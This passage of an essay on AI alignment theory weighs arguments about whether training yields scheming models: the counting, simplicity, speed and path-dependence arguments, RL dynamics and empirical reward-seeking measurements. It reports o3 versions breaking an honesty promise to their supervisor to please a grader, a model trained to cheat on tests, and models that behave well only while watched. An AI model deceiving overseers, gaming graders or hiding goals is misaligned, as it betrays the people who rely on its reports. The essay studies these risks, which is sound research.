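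Speed favours the intended goal, because a schemer has to keep working out that good behaviour serves its real aim and look for chances to defect. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of simpler goals, and suggests that engineers could increase the disadvantage by putting systems under time pressure. Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that this will help much. He cites double descent, in which networks just large enough to fit their training data have the worst test error, and infers that real data favour simple algorithms over fast ones.

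That inference is doubtful because a ridge penalty can remove the peak without changing the number of parameters, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of how many steps a computation takes. None of the five accounts measures running time, so the speed argument currently has the least theory behind it.

### The order of learning

The arguments so far treat training as a choice among finished systems. Hubinger calls this low path dependence, meaning that similar training runs produce much the same system, and he leans slightly towards it, citing grokking and the experiments by Mingard and colleagues. With high path dependence, what a system learns early affects what it becomes. His evidence for this is that copies of the language model BERT sometimes generalized very differently after the same further training.

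In the path-dependent version of his argument, a system first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, a game-playing system trained with a coin always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. If training corrects such substitutes before the system understands that it is being trained, the system ends up with the intended goal. If the system understands this first, training only has to extend the rough goal into the distant future, and the system will then do what training rewards in order to achieve that goal later. After that, performance no longer depends on what the goal is, so training has little effect on the goal.

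Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but describes several obstacles. Gradient descent works in small steps, each of which would have to improve performance. Before a system understands its situation, training penalizes any goal that lowers its reward. A schemer's goal might also keep changing, which would defeat the purpose of protecting it. The coin experiment is also mildly reassuring. According to another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, the system learned to seek the coin once the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes.

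The kernel account allows little path dependence. In the kernel limit, training on squared error from the same starting values reaches the same exact fit regardless of the order of the examples, provided training continues until all of them are fit. When features can change, early differences can grow, as in the four-parameter network with small starting values. An argument from path dependence therefore assumes that training happens outside the kernel regime.

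### One intended goal and a hundred others

Suppose 101 goals would produce perfect behaviour in training. One is the intended goal, and each of the other 100 takes 3 more bits to describe. If training samples goals with probability proportional to 2^(−length), each unintended goal is an eighth as likely as the intended one. Together, the unintended goals are 100/8 = 12.5 times as likely, so training produces the intended goal only about 7% of the time. If training instead always picks the goal with the shortest description, it produces the intended goal every time.

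There are also cases in between. If the probability is proportional to 2^(−b × length), the odds of getting an unintended goal are 100 × 2^(−3b), which falls below 1 when b is more than about 2.2.

| How training chooses | Account that could support it | Odds of an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Samples, b = 1 | Singular learning theory, if volume follows description length | 12.5 to 1 |
| Samples, b = 2 | The same, with a steeper preference | 1.6 to 1 |
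| Samples, b = 3 | The same, steeper still | 0.2 to 1 |
| Takes the shortest description | Compression, or implicit bias if the norm ranks the goals in the same way | 0 |
| Keeps the first goal it learns | Mean-field, or another theory of feature learning | Not set by length |

Hubinger moves between the first and fourth rows. He starts by counting the systems of each kind, then compares only the simplest one of each kind, arguing that this approximates the full count well. The approximation fails here, because the comparison favours the intended goal by 8 to 1 while the full count disfavours it by 12.5 to 1. It works when the number of goals grows slowly as descriptions get longer.

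Hubinger also describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater". The number is how much extra selection designers would need to overcome training's bias against alignment, about 3.6 bits in this example. He thinks 10 bits might be manageable but 10,000 could require a fundamental change in how training works.

In singular learning theory, the preference among goals also depends on the amount of data. Suppose the region of parameter space for the intended goal has a learning coefficient 1 lower than the region for each of 100 unintended goals, and all else is equal. With n examples, the odds of an unintended goal are then 100 to n, which is even at 100 examples and 1 to 10 at 1,000. If the unintended goals have the lower coefficients, more data makes an unintended goal more likely.

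If training is strongly path dependent, neither lengths nor volumes need affect which goal a system ends up with. If systems learn the intended goal first in 30% of training runs and never lose it, 30% of the trained systems will have it.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it then writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model produces the answers it is trained on, there is no fixed data set to fit, so theorems about posteriors and about fitting the training data exactly don't carry over directly.

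One Bayesian result does carry over in part. Belrose and Pope note that reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the pretrained model amounts to Bayesian inference with that model as the prior. If r(y) is the reward for an answer y and β is the strength of the penalty, the optimal trained model gives y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is its probability under the pretrained model. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the ratio they had before. If a pretrained model reasons about the task a thousand times as often as it reasons about the grader, and both kinds of reasoning earn full marks, the same ratio holds afterwards. The prior that matters here comes from the pretraining text, not from a programming language. But the formula can't distinguish goals that lead to identical answers, and actual training may not use the penalty or reach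 the optimum.

Before training reaches an optimum, strategies compete. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect that depends on the model's starting point. In a simple version, training can reinforce a strategy only when the model tries it, so the probability p of a rare, successful strategy grows at a rate proportional to p². The time the strategy takes to become common is then inversely proportional to its starting probability.

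Suppose training is divided equally among N tasks. A trick that works on only one task starts at probability h and gets 1/N of the practice, so the time it takes to become common is proportional to N/h. Reasoning about what the grader rewards helps on every task, so if it starts at probability g, the time it takes is proportional to 1/g. It therefore becomes common before the tricks do when N is greater than h/g. If each trick starts at 1% and reasoning about the grader starts at 0.01%, this happens when there are more than 100 tasks.

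*Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in its own toy model, where more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-workers, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, to give researchers a common way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. In the example with N tasks, training favors reasoning about the grader because it helps on every task, but doing what the user intended would also help on every task. Variety can therefore explain why training favors a general strategy over narrow tricks, but not which general strategy it favors.

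### Measuring reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning makes models do what they believe their grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The more the two copies' behaviour differs in the direction their documents say the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is.

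In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed little. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

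These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to, and the method doesn't require the model to have a goal slot. They are weaker evidence for scheming, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal, and only a model that does the latter could be a schemer. The trend also varied between evaluations and came from a single training run.

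*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect measured in o3. The two models differ in many ways, so this result doesn't refute the o3 measurements, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking may also be harder to correct than the mistake in the coin game. There, moving the coin meant that two goals that had previously earned the same reward now earned different ones. But whenever a grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that does what its designers intended score equally well, so more correctly graded examples can't separate them.

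There is little direct evidence on path dependence in reinforcement learning. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project with 60 runs of a small language model, all starting from the same parameters and using the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models ranged from one that claimed human-like feelings to one that produced strings of hyphenated words. But each model scored its own answers, so the reward could also diverge between runs. The project shows that small differences can grow, but not that they would grow under a fixed grader.

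### Findings that would change these estimates

People who expect misaligned goals should become less worried if repeated training runs, from the same pretrained model and with the same grader, consistently produced systems that do what their designers want even when the grader would score other behaviour higher. Evidence that the intended behaviour fills most of the relevant parameter space would weaken the counting argument, and so would a preference for short descriptions strong enough to outweigh the number of alternatives. Carlsmith already thinks that extra reasoning counts against schemers, so measurements showing that this reasoning takes a lot of computation would be a reason to lower his 25% estimate.

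Belrose and Pope expect networks not to scheme, partly because scheming seems to require long chains of reasoning and a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues, while networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their inputs. They should become more worried if ordinary training, without deliberate prompting or planted goals, produced models that behave well only while they believe someone is watching. OpenAI reports that more capable models appear more aware of their situation, which removes one obstacle to such behaviour but does not show that it will arise. A steady rise in reward-seeking across several model families, as training became longer and more varied, would also count against their expectation, especially if the models sought reward to protect some other goal.

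Researchers could inform both sides by starting many reinforcement learning runs from one pretrained model, varying the random seed and the number of tasks separately, and applying the test from Højmark and colleagues to each result. If runs with different seeds agreed, the arguments about volume and simplicity would be the relevant ones. If they differed widely, researchers would need to know what each model had learned first.
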